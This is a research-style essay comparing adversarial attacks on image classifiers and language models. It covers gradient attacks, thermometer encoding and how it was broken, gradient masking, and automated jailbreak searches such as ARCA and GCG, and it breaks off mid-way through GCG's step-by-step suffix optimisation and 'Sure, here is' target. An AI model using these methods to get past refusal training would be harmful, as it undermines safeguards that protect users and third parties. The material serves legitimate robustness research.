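# Discrete Inputs and Adversarial Robustness: Language Models Compared with Vision Models

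## Pixels, tokens and four meanings of "robust"

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's resistance to inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers first studied it at length in image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an input built by search to make a model behave in a way its developer did not intend, and such inputs are easy to build for image classifiers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, take text instead. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for wording, called a jailbreak, that gets past the refusal.

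An attacker can slightly change each brightness value in an image, but text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, with no small steps between them. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, attribute the ease of attacking vision models to their continuous inputs, and call the discreteness of tokens the core obstacle to automated attacks on language models. That view is common and probably right as far as it goes, but it fits two different situations, and the difference should matter a great deal to a defender. Language models might have fewer adversarial examples than image models, or they might have plenty that the usual tools fail to find.

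### Fooling an image classifier in small steps

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network labelled correctly and used an optimiser to find very small changes that would alter the label. This worked for every network and image they tried. In one set of unrelated photographs, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced it to zero.

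*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Each shift is too small to see, but n is very large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so shifting each one by 1/255 of the brightness range changes the sum as much as moving about 590 values of average weight from black to full brightness.

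Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. The attacker needs a loss L, a number that scores the model's output against some target, and its gradient, which lists how fast L changes with each input value. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label. In their best-known demonstration, ε matched the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, and the model's label still changed.

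The standard attack since then has been projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by fixing a set of allowed inputs. For a pixel bound ε, the set holds every image x′ in which no value differs from the original x by more than ε:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, with 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1

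PGD then repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the nearest allowed image. With a pixel bound the projection is simple, because it moves any value outside its allowed interval to the nearest edge. Suppose ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255. A pixel value that starts at level 120 out of 255 can move two levels per step and can end anywhere from 112 to 128. An attacker who wants a particular wrong output flips the sign of the step and reduces the loss for that output instead.

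The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the worst allowed image, because a network's loss has many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests, though it can't prove, that gradient methods weren't missing anything much worse. Defenses have been less successful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described robustness to small pixel changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

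### From a string to a vector

A language model takes tokens as input rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the string into these tokens, which are entries in the model's fixed vocabulary, each usually a word or part of a word. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, puts typical vocabularies between 10,000 and several hundred thousand entries, with about 50,000 in the models he attacked. The cut depends on the whole string, so one typing error can change several tokens and shift the position of everything after them. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a comparison of random and adversarial changes to text, warns that its measurements for typos mix all of these effects.

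Each token has a number from 1 to V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The number is only a label, so tokens 4,001 and 4,002 may have nothing in common. The model uses the number to look up a row in a table E with V rows and d columns. That row is the token's embedding, the vector of d real numbers that the rest of the network processes. The rest of the network is differentiable, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is as easy to compute as the gradient with respect to an image.

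It even extends one stage further back. Looking up a row has no derivative, but as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, the lookup gives the same answer as a matrix multiplication that does have one. Write the token as a one-hot vector o, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. Then the embedding is e = oE, and the chain rule gives a slope for every entry of o. From these slopes an attacker can estimate what would happen to the loss if token v replaced the current token u:

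estimated change = (E_v − E_u) · ∇ₑL

One backward pass through the network yields this estimate for the entire vocabulary.

So text does have gradients, but a small step along the gradient turns the one-hot vector into something like 97% of one token plus traces of many others, and turns the embedding into a vector that belongs to no token. A model can process such a vector, but an attacker can't type it.

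*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) draws the distinction in terms of hard and soft prompts. A hard prompt consists of real tokens and can be entered in any text box. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen vectors used in place of token embeddings. These vectors usually match no real tokens, and using them requires control over the model's internals. An attacker with that control can optimise a soft prompt without ever converting it to text, which is an embedding-space attack. An attacker without it must end up with real tokens. One way to do this is a continuous relaxation, which replaces the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of tokens, runs gradient descent on the weights, and rounds the result to a real token at the end.

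PGD can be applied to tokens by projecting each vector to the nearest token after every step, but Wen and colleagues note that the vectors stop moving if the nearest tokens are far away and the step size is not well tuned. A small step ends at a point that matches no token, so the projection returns the vector to where it started. Under a pixel bound, a small step normally produces another allowed image, which the projection leaves unchanged, so progress accumulates.

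### Pixels are discrete too

Discreteness alone cannot fully explain the difference between language and vision models, because digital images are also discrete. Each colour value in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255. When PGD runs on real numbers, it produces images that such a file cannot store exactly.

Attackers mostly ignore the fact that pixels take whole-number values. This rarely causes problems, and those it does cause have a known fix. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) solved the continuous problem and then rounded each value to the nearest level, which slightly weakened the attack. Where that mattered, a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time always restored the lost quality. Rounding rarely affects attacks that change pixels by 10%, but the 2016 attacks made much smaller changes, some close in size to the rounding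 itself. For that reason, *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) recommends counting an image attack as successful only if it still works on whole-number pixels.

The difficulty of attacking text depends on the size of the smallest step compared with the distance over which the gradient is informative, so discreteness alone explains it poorly. Pixel brightness is also discrete, but levels 120 and 121 have almost the same effect on a classifier. The smallest possible change to a token, as *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) points out, is a jump to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, and that neighbour may be far away. A vocabulary has about 50,000 points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of that space is empty.

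Text also gives an attacker far fewer options, which can be measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify an input. An 8-bit colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits.

| What the attacker controls | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 × 8 | about 1,204,000 |
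| Same image, each value within 8 levels of the original | 150,528 × log₂(17) | up to about 615,000 |
| 20 tokens, vocabulary of 50,000 | 20 × log₂(50,000) | about 312 |
| One free vector of 512 numbers, 16 bits each | 512 × 16 | 8,192 |

The second row is the striking one. An image attacker who may not make any visible change still has nearly two thousand times as many bits as an attacker who may write any 20 tokens whatever. A text attacker would need a prompt of almost 40,000 tokens to draw level. The last row describes a single position of a soft prompt, and it alone beats the 20 typed tokens by a factor of 26. (It is an upper limit; Fort doubts that models make use of all 16 bits.)

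Twenty tokens still allow around 10⁹⁴ different prompts, too many for any computer to list, and an attacker needs only one that works. The small number of tokens therefore does not by itself show that a model is robust. It does, however, deprive the attacker of the many small independent contributions that make the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues so effective on images.

### A vocabulary of three tokens

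A toy example shows both of the ways in which gradients mislead a text attacker. Let the embedding be a single number e, and let the vocabulary have three tokens, at −1, 0 and 2. The attacker wants to minimise the loss

L(e) = (e − 0.9)²

If any number were allowed, the attacker would choose e = 0.9, where the loss is zero. A relaxation finds this solution easily by mixing 55% of the token at 0 with 45% of the token at 2, which averages 0.9. But the attacker must submit a real token. The two obvious ways of rounding, choosing the closest token or the one with the largest weight, both select the token at 0, where the loss is 0.81. This rise from 0 to 0.81 is the relaxation gap, the increase in the attacker's loss when a relaxed solution is converted to real tokens. The token at 0 has the lowest loss of the three, so a better rounding method would not reduce the gap.

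We now start at token 0, without the relaxation. The slope there is 2 × (0 − 0.9) = −1.8, so the loss falls as e increases. The predicted change in loss for each jump is the slope times the length of the jump.

| Token | Loss there | Predicted change from token 0 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.61 | +1.80 | +2.80 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.21 | −3.60 | +0.40 |

The gradient predicts that switching to token 2 will lower the loss by 3.6, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.81 and, being a square, can't be negative. The loss actually rises by 0.40. For this loss, the prediction is off by exactly the square of the jump, so a jump of 2 adds an error of 4, which more than cancels the predicted fall. From the same starting point, a jump of 1/255, or one brightness level, would add an error of 0.000015 to a predicted fall of 0.007, which is about 0.2%.

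The problem gets worse if the attacker keeps following the prediction. At token 2 the slope is +2.2, so the largest predicted fall comes from jumping to −1. At −1 the slope is −3.8, so the largest predicted fall comes from jumping back to 2. The search alternates between these two bad tokens forever and never returns to the good one, because a straight-line prediction always falls most at the token farthest away in the downhill direction. PGD with projection to the nearest token can get stuck at a single token instead. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves from 0 to 0.18, rounds back to 0, and repeats. Here 0 happens to be the best token, but PGD would also get stuck at a bad one if the steps were small enough.

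Real models show the same weakness in a milder form. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks that swap tokens, lists the assumptions behind the gradient estimate, which are that the loss is nearly linear around the current input and that the rest of the input stays fixed. *GlitchMiner* (2024) similarly criticizes existing token searches for applying a local approximation to tokens that are not close to the current one.

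Cardoso and colleagues measured how much information the token gradient retains. For interpretability research, they searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 such features, they tried replacement tokens drawn from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones helped. Within that shortlist, a better rank barely raised the odds of an improvement, but a disproportionate share of the total gain came from tokens near the top. The token gradient therefore seems noisy but useful, though the results might differ for jailbreaks.

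In practice, an attacker uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising token replacements, runs the model on some of them, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. *How Perturbations Propagate* uses a shortlist of 50 tokens per position. The greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, uses the same principle. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, observe that one candidate would be enough if the gradient were accurate. Attackers have to test more because tokens can't be changed in small steps, which makes the gradient's estimates unreliable.

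### Existence, findability, cost and transfer

Zou and colleagues remark that discrete tokens limit the effective dimension of the input and also seem to make the search computationally difficult. People often use "robust" for both effects without distinguishing them, but they have very different consequences for a defender, so it helps to split the word into four questions.

Whether harmful inputs exist depends on the model and the set of allowed inputs, not on anyone's skill at finding them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the largest change in output over all allowed inputs. A successful attack gives a lower bound on that change, and a mathematical certificate gives an upper bound. A failed attack gives neither. Changing the set of allowed inputs can change whether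 a harmful one exists. For example, the toy attacker can get a loss below 0.5 with a soft prompt but not with any hard prompt.

Another question is whether an attacker can find the harmful inputs that exist. Suppose instead that a loss below 1 is good enough, so that the token at 0 is harmful. An attacker who starts at −1 and follows the gradient never reaches it, while one who tests both alternatives finds it on the first attempt. The model is the same in both cases, so it would be odd to call it robust in only one of them. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built tests around this distinction between whether a harmful input exists and whether an attack finds it. They first used brute force to establish that a suitable prompt existed, then ran the attack they were testing, so any failure had to be due to the attack.

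The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient to find an adversarial input, while a token search needs a gradient and a batch of trial runs at every step. Zou and colleagues note that the trial runs take up most of the computation. Because searches can take this much computation, Schwinn and colleagues want the definition of an attacker to include computational effort. Cryptography, which Mądry and colleagues also invoke, offers a precedent: codes are considered secure if they resist attackers with limited computing time, even though unlimited attackers could break them. But cryptographers have studied the hardness of their problems for decades, whereas the only evidence that token search is hard comes from the algorithms people have tried so far, and a better one could appear at any time.

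Attacks that use gradients are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights, but many commercial models are black boxes that only accept inputs and return outputs. An attacker can still target these models through transfer, which means optimising an attack on one model and using it successfully on another. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in their first experiments, where adversarial digits made for one small network fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Text gives the attacker an advantage here because another model will accept the same sentence. Wen and colleagues note that a soft prompt does not carry over, because models differ in the dimension and layout of their embedding spaces.

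A model can be robust in any combination of these senses. For example, it might have countless adversarial examples that are hard to find but work everywhere once found. For a company that serves one model to millions of people, that is hardly better than no robustness at all, because one patient attacker can publish the result.

### Why a success rate for images is not a success rate for text

Papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Comparing the rate for an image attack with the rate for a jailbreak doesn't show which model is more robust, because the attackers work under different constraints.

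An image attacker usually has to keep changes to a given picture too small to see. Rando and colleagues explain that if the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, the label would change without the classifier making a mistake, so the attack is only interesting if the picture still shows a cat. In a jailbreak, the correct behaviour doesn't depend on the input in this way, because the developer wants no harmful output for any prompt. There is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, including gibberish. They do limit the length of the text in the typical optimisation attack. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, gave the older text attacks 30 tokens.

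So the image attacker works under tight limits on content but has an enormous number of bits to change, while the text attacker can write anything but has very few bits. The two still differ when the limits are removed. An unbounded image attacker succeeds trivially, by submitting a different picture. Schwinn and colleagues point out that researchers used this as a sanity check, because if a defence survived an unbounded attack, the evaluation was broken. They wrote that this check was no longer available for language models, since as of early 2025 even unconstrained attacks could not break the models without considerable manual effort. Human jailbreakers still outperformed the automatic methods, which they took as a sign that evaluations based on automatic attacks overestimated robustness. That seems right, because the prompts people write show that there are successful attacks the automatic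 search misses.

"Success" also means different things for the two kinds of model. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. An attack on a language model succeeds if the output is judged harmful, and researchers usually leave that judgement to another language model. According to Rando and colleagues, many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Lian and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.71% across 26 open models, for prompts that had to read as coherent text but did not have to resemble any particular original. PGD often comes close to 100% against an undefended image classifier, but that rate isn't comparable, because it measures wrong labels on images that must stay close to an original.

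The constraints on attackers can also vary within text. Carlini and colleagues distinguish the malicious user, who has no reason to hide anything from the model's operator, from the malicious third party, who plants instructions in an email or web page that somebody else's assistant will process. The third party may need the text to pass unnoticed, a constraint similar to the requirement that an image attacker's changes be invisible. A cleaner comparison of images and text would keep the model, the goal and the judge fixed and change only the kind of input. Vision-language models make this possible because they accept both.

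## Thermometer encoding: image inputs made discrete as a defence

Text is inherently discrete. In 2018, vision researchers made image inputs discrete too, hoping to stop adversarial examples, but another group broke the defence the same year. The defence had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find, which the researchers who proposed it at first mistook for real robustness.

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With l levels, digit k is 1 if the value x is above the threshold k/l:

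τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, otherwise 0, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. The number of ones rises with brightness, like mercury in a thermometer, so 0.76 has one more and 0.16 has five fewer. Similar brightnesses therefore get similar codes, which is not true of the one-hot vectors that represent tokens.

Ian Goodfellow co-authored the paper, and the encoding is meant to break the linearity that he argues lets many tiny shifts add up. With the encoding, the first layer has a separate weight for each threshold instead of a single weight for each pixel's brightness. Its response can therefore rise or fall by any amount at each threshold, and a shift that crosses no threshold has no effect. Buckman and colleagues also reported evidence that the encoding helped networks learn less linear boundaries between classes.

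Thermometer encoding was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a pixel bound of 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels out of 256. A pixel at 0.66 can move between 0.629 and 0.691, which crosses no threshold. But the thresholds are 0.1 apart and the attacker's range is 0.062 wide, so if brightnesses were spread evenly across the scale, about 56% of them would have a threshold within reach. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the attacker would have about 1,700 yes-or-no choices. That is over five times the information in 20 tokens, so there was little reason to expect the encoding alone to eliminate adversarial examples.

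Buckman and colleagues reported that combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. The encoding alone still gave 50%, while an undefended network would get close to zero.

### A slope for the staircase

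Thermometer encoding is a step function of each pixel's value, so its derivative is zero between thresholds. By the chain rule, the loss gradient at every pixel is also zero, and PGD can't use it to find an attack. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the attacker's gradients become useless although adversarial examples may remain. Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work, so they built an attack that searched over the encoded inputs, called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). They used it both to train the model and to test it.

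Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found a better attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and concluded that seven relied on gradient masking. Some added randomness, and others ran so many computational steps that the gradient vanished or exploded. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

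Against thermometer encoding they used backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, staircase included, and so obtains the true loss. On the way back, the attacker replaces the slope of the staircase with the slope of a smoother function that resembles it. Here that function is a set of ramps:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

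For a brightness of 0.66, the ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each up to a whole number gives the real code, 1111110000. The first six ramps have slope 1 at this point and the other four have slope 0, so the attacker estimates the pixel's gradient by adding up the gradients at the first six digits. This estimate is crude because it counts thresholds that a small change could never reach, such as the one at 0.1, and ignores the next one up, at 0.7. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks using such inaccurate gradients still work, though they may need more steps.

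An even simpler substitute works when a defence hardly alters the image, as with JPEG compression or reducing the number of brightness levels. On the backward pass, the attacker treats the defence's output as equal to its input, which gives a slope of 1.

It matters that the attack uses the approximation only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the ramps in both directions, which is a continuous relaxation, was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. The attacker would then be optimising against a different network from the one under attack, and would probably lose much of the gain on returning to the real one. Token searches such as GCG avoid this problem because they use the real model's loss to choose between candidates.

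A year later, *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacked the same models without using gradients. It draws a few hundred altered images from a bell-shaped distribution around the original, scores each on the real model, and shifts the distribution towards the best-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 bound. *NATTACK*'s success rates leave out images the model already got wrong, so the last column converts them into accuracy over the whole test set.

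| Model | LS-PGA | BPDA | Gradient-free search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | about 8% |
| Ordinary pixels, adversarial training | – | 47% (no staircase, so ordinary PGD) | about 45% |

Thermometer encoding alone gave no protection against a competent attack. Models that combined it with adversarial training were much less robust than models adversarially trained on ordinary pixels. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training. The model was trained only against LS-PGA, which was weak, so it did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

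In the middle row, the defence stays the same, but accuracy falls from 80% to 30% to about 8% as the search improves. The details of the search can matter as much as its general type. An older black-box attack, which estimates gradients from sampled scores, succeeded on 42.3% of images against the adversarially trained thermometer model. Li and colleagues raised this to 90.9% by changing how the attack handled the pixel bound, which coordinates it searched in and how it scaled its scores. Another black-box attack, ZOO, succeeded on 99.3% of images against an undefended network and 0.0% against both thermometer models. ZOO avoids backpropagation but still estimates slopes from the model's outputs, and its changes to the pixels were presumably too small to cross a threshold.

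### The clue in the original results

Buckman and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They took images that fooled an adversarially trained model without the encoding and tested the thermometer model on them. Its accuracy fell to 67%, compared with 80% under their white-box attack.

A white-box attack should be at least as effective as a transfer attack, because a white-box attacker can submit exactly the same images. Even without BPDA, these results showed that the true accuracy was at most 67% and that the white-box search had missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test set.

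Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking, which also involve a stronger attack doing worse than a weaker one. A single gradient step may beat many small steps, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none. The attack's success rate may also fail to rise as the bound on changes to the image grows, or stay below 100% even with no bound. They warn that some cases of masking may show none of these signs.

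*Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) extended the transfer idea by training smooth networks to imitate the adversarially trained thermometer model's output scores on noisy copies of the test images. Attacks on four of these imitations fooled the real model on 100 out of 100 images, taking about 69 seconds per image, and the attacker did not need to know that there was a defence. The 100% success rate is less impressive because the attack was not held to the 0.031 bound. Its average change had a Euclidean length of 2.79, while the most the bound allows is 1.72, reached by shifting all 3,072 values by 0.031.

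After this warning, researchers made it standard practice to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way.

### When rounding does remove adversarial examples

Making inputs discrete can help in some cases. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, worked out when it does for defences that replace every pixel with the nearest entry in a short list of codes. The codes have to be far enough apart that an attacker can't push a pixel from one to another, while preserving enough of the picture for a classifier to work.

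Their theorem covers an idealised case in which natural pixels cluster around a few true codes. Suppose the true codes are at least 16 units apart, natural pixels lie within 2 units of them, the defender has estimated each code to within just under 1 unit, and the attacker can move a pixel by just under 5. The last three distances add up to less than 8, half the minimum distance between codes, so the attacked pixel still rounds to the right code. The defender's network then has to handle only the small errors in the estimated codes.

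MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, comes close to this ideal because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Chen and colleagues rounded every pixel to one of two levels, an ordinary network's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 75%, and its accuracy on clean images barely changed. They used a BPDA-style attack, so the gain is not just due to PGD getting stuck. They could also prove that some images were safe by listing and checking every rounded image the attacker could produce. This certified 96.43% of the test images as safe from any attack within a bound of 0.1, but only 4.31% at 0.3, mainly because there were too many combinations to list.

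CIFAR-10 colours are spread continuously, with no obvious gaps. When they were rounded to two levels and the network was retrained to suit, accuracy under attack was 46%, but clean accuracy fell from 95% to 80%. With sixteen levels, clean accuracy recovered to 94%, but accuracy under attack dropped to 14%. For a network already adversarially trained, rounding raised accuracy under attack from 45.5% to 47.2% at best.

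Chen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a single pixel whose brightness scale is divided into m narrow bands, with correct labels that alternate between two classes. If the defender uses far fewer than m codes, each code covers bands of both classes and the classifier makes mistakes on clean images. With about m codes the classifier can be accurate, but neighbouring codes are so close that the attacker can easily move between them. They argue that ordinary networks have something like this striped structure around most natural images. They also counted the rounded images within an attacker's reach and found about 2⁴⁷ (47 bits) for the median MNIST image and about 300²⁷⁶ (some 2,270 bits) for CIFAR-10 with 300 codes.

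Recent experiments on a different kind of classifier support the theory. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, studied models that look up binary patterns in memory tables. These models take thermometer codes as their normal input and have no gradient for anyone to mask. The paper defines an image's threshold exposure as the number of thresholds within the attacker's reach:

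H(x) = number of pairs (j, k) with |xⱼ − τⱼₖ| ≤ ε

Here τⱼₖ is the k-th threshold for pixel j. If H(x) is zero, the code cannot change and the image is provably safe. Most images do not meet this condition. Coutinho and colleagues ran a trial-and-error search that moved one MNIST pixel at a time just across a threshold. It succeeded on 62% of images with one threshold per pixel and on 95% with six, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. Coarse rounding therefore removed some adversarial examples with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but most images could still be attacked successfully.

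The position of the thresholds matters too. One of the models, BTHOWeN, concentrates its thresholds where the training values are densest, which is roughly the opposite of what Chen and colleagues would recommend. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel cut its accuracy from 95% to 10%, no better than guessing. With evenly spaced thresholds and otherwise the same settings, its accuracy under that noise was 94%.

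### Fewer bad inputs, or a hidden gradient?

Anyone who proposes a defence now has to show whether it removes harmful inputs or only hides the gradient that leads to them. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) gives a typical check. Attacks transferred from an undefended encoder failed against the defended one just as direct attacks did, and direct attacks succeeded once the perturbation bound was large enough. Both results are evidence against gradient masking. The paper also tested JPEG compression, which stopped attacks that weren't designed for it, but an adaptive attack restored most of the damage. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a compression defence by replacing its gradient with random noise. The attack performed about as well as before, so the real gradient had given the attacker almost no useful information.

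Masking can also happen by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers of ballot images became so confident that their gradients were exactly zero in limited-precision arithmetic. Rounding a language model's weights to save memory can also cause masking. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that attackers can get around this by building the attack on a full-precision copy of the model.

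Thermometer encoding resembles rounded weights much more than it resembles tokens. A pixel has a brightness before it is encoded, and researchers already knew that similar networks without the encoding were easy to fool. Text has no continuous original. BPDA worked because a ramp approximates the encoding's staircase, but there is no series of intermediate words between "cat" and "ostrich". Language models do have gradients, though these are unreliable over the distance to another token. Learned image tokenisers, which turn pictures into entries from a codebook, are a closer analogue of text tokens.

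The comparison between stronger and weaker attackers also applies to text. In early 2025, people typing jailbreaks by hand still outperformed a search with full access to the weights, which is the same pattern as the 67% result. However, text researchers had no undefended version of the model on which to confirm that adversarial examples existed, so they had to establish this by brute force.

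## Text attacks that failed in 2023, and the one that worked

Carlini and colleagues ran that brute-force check in June 2023, just after the best text attacks of the time had failed against an aligned chatbot. Either the chatbot was robust or the attacks were weak. The check suggested that the attacks were weak, and a much stronger one appeared a month later.

### Thirty tokens against a chatbot

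In these experiments, the attacker tried to make a model respond to a harmless conversation with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could add 30 tokens to the user's message but could not change the marker that follows the message and opens the model's reply. Carlini and colleagues attacked three models: GPT-2, an early language model with no chat training; LLaMA, which they describe as trained to chat but not aligned; and Vicuna, which they describe as a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic and otherwise harmful output.

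They used two attacks. GBDA is a continuous relaxation. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced the other, ARCA, as a way to look for unexpected behaviour before a model's release. ARCA searches for a prompt x and an output o together, for example an innocent prompt and an insulting completion, by maximising

φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

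Here φ scores how well the pair matches what the auditor is looking for, p(o | x) is the probability that the model produces o after x, and λ sets the balance between the two. ARCA changes one token at a time, using the gradient to choose a shortlist of replacements to test. It averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, whereas earlier token searches used the gradient at the current one. Averaging worked better in the experiments of Jones and colleagues.

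The table gives success rates with the 30 added tokens placed before or after the user's question.

| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, but the LLaMA results make it doubtful that alignment training was the reason. LLaMA had no alignment training, yet ARCA succeeded on it only 2% of the time when its tokens came before the question, less often than on Vicuna. Something other than alignment must have stopped the attack there, probably the distance between the attacker's tokens and the reply.

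### A test with a known answer

To test whether the attacks were missing solutions, Carlini and colleagues needed cases where one definitely existed. They put many different token sequences in front of pieces of text from Wikipedia, trying every possible sequence where they could and a million random ones where they couldn't, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack" it almost always produces "Obama", but a few contexts, such as one that opens a bracket just before the name, lead to something else. They chose a continuation that only about one context in a million produces and tested whether each attack could find any context that produces it.

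A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so around 2,500 of them should work if one in a million does. With 20 tokens, the number of working sequences has more than 80 digits. Someone guessing at random would find one within a million attempts about 63% of the time.

ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Carlini and colleagues then made the task easier by letting the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed. With ten times as many, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%, so both still failed on most cases even though every case had a known solution.

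This result shows that a failed attack was almost no evidence of robustness in mid-2023, but it does not show that Vicuna had harmful inputs to find. The test used GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute, and its target words were unusual rather than toxic. For evidence about aligned models, Carlini and colleagues relied on chatbots that accept images. By changing pixels, they could make these chatbots produce toxic text every time. The language model inside each chatbot clearly had inputs that made it produce toxic text, though those inputs weren't text themselves. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed against an aligned model.

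### How GCG searches

Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and his co-author Milad Nasr, published the greedy coordinate gradient attack in July 2023. The attacker adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, to a request that the model would normally refuse. The search changes only the suffix.

GCG's loss depends on the probability of a particular opening to the reply, in which the model agrees and restates the request ("Sure, here is…"). A model that has begun this way usually carries on and answers. If the opening consists of tokens t₁ to t_H and x is the full prompt, the loss is

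L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Without the restatement, a suffix could meet the objective by changing the subject. If the target were just "Sure", a suffix that replaced the request with one for a joke would score very well without getting the model to answer the original request.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives a million slopes, one for every possible single-token swap.
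2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose slopes predict the largest fall in the loss. This leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Choose 512 of those swaps at random and run the model on each, which gives the true loss.
4. Adopt the swap with the lowest true loss.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, or 256,000 trial runs of the model, for each suffix.

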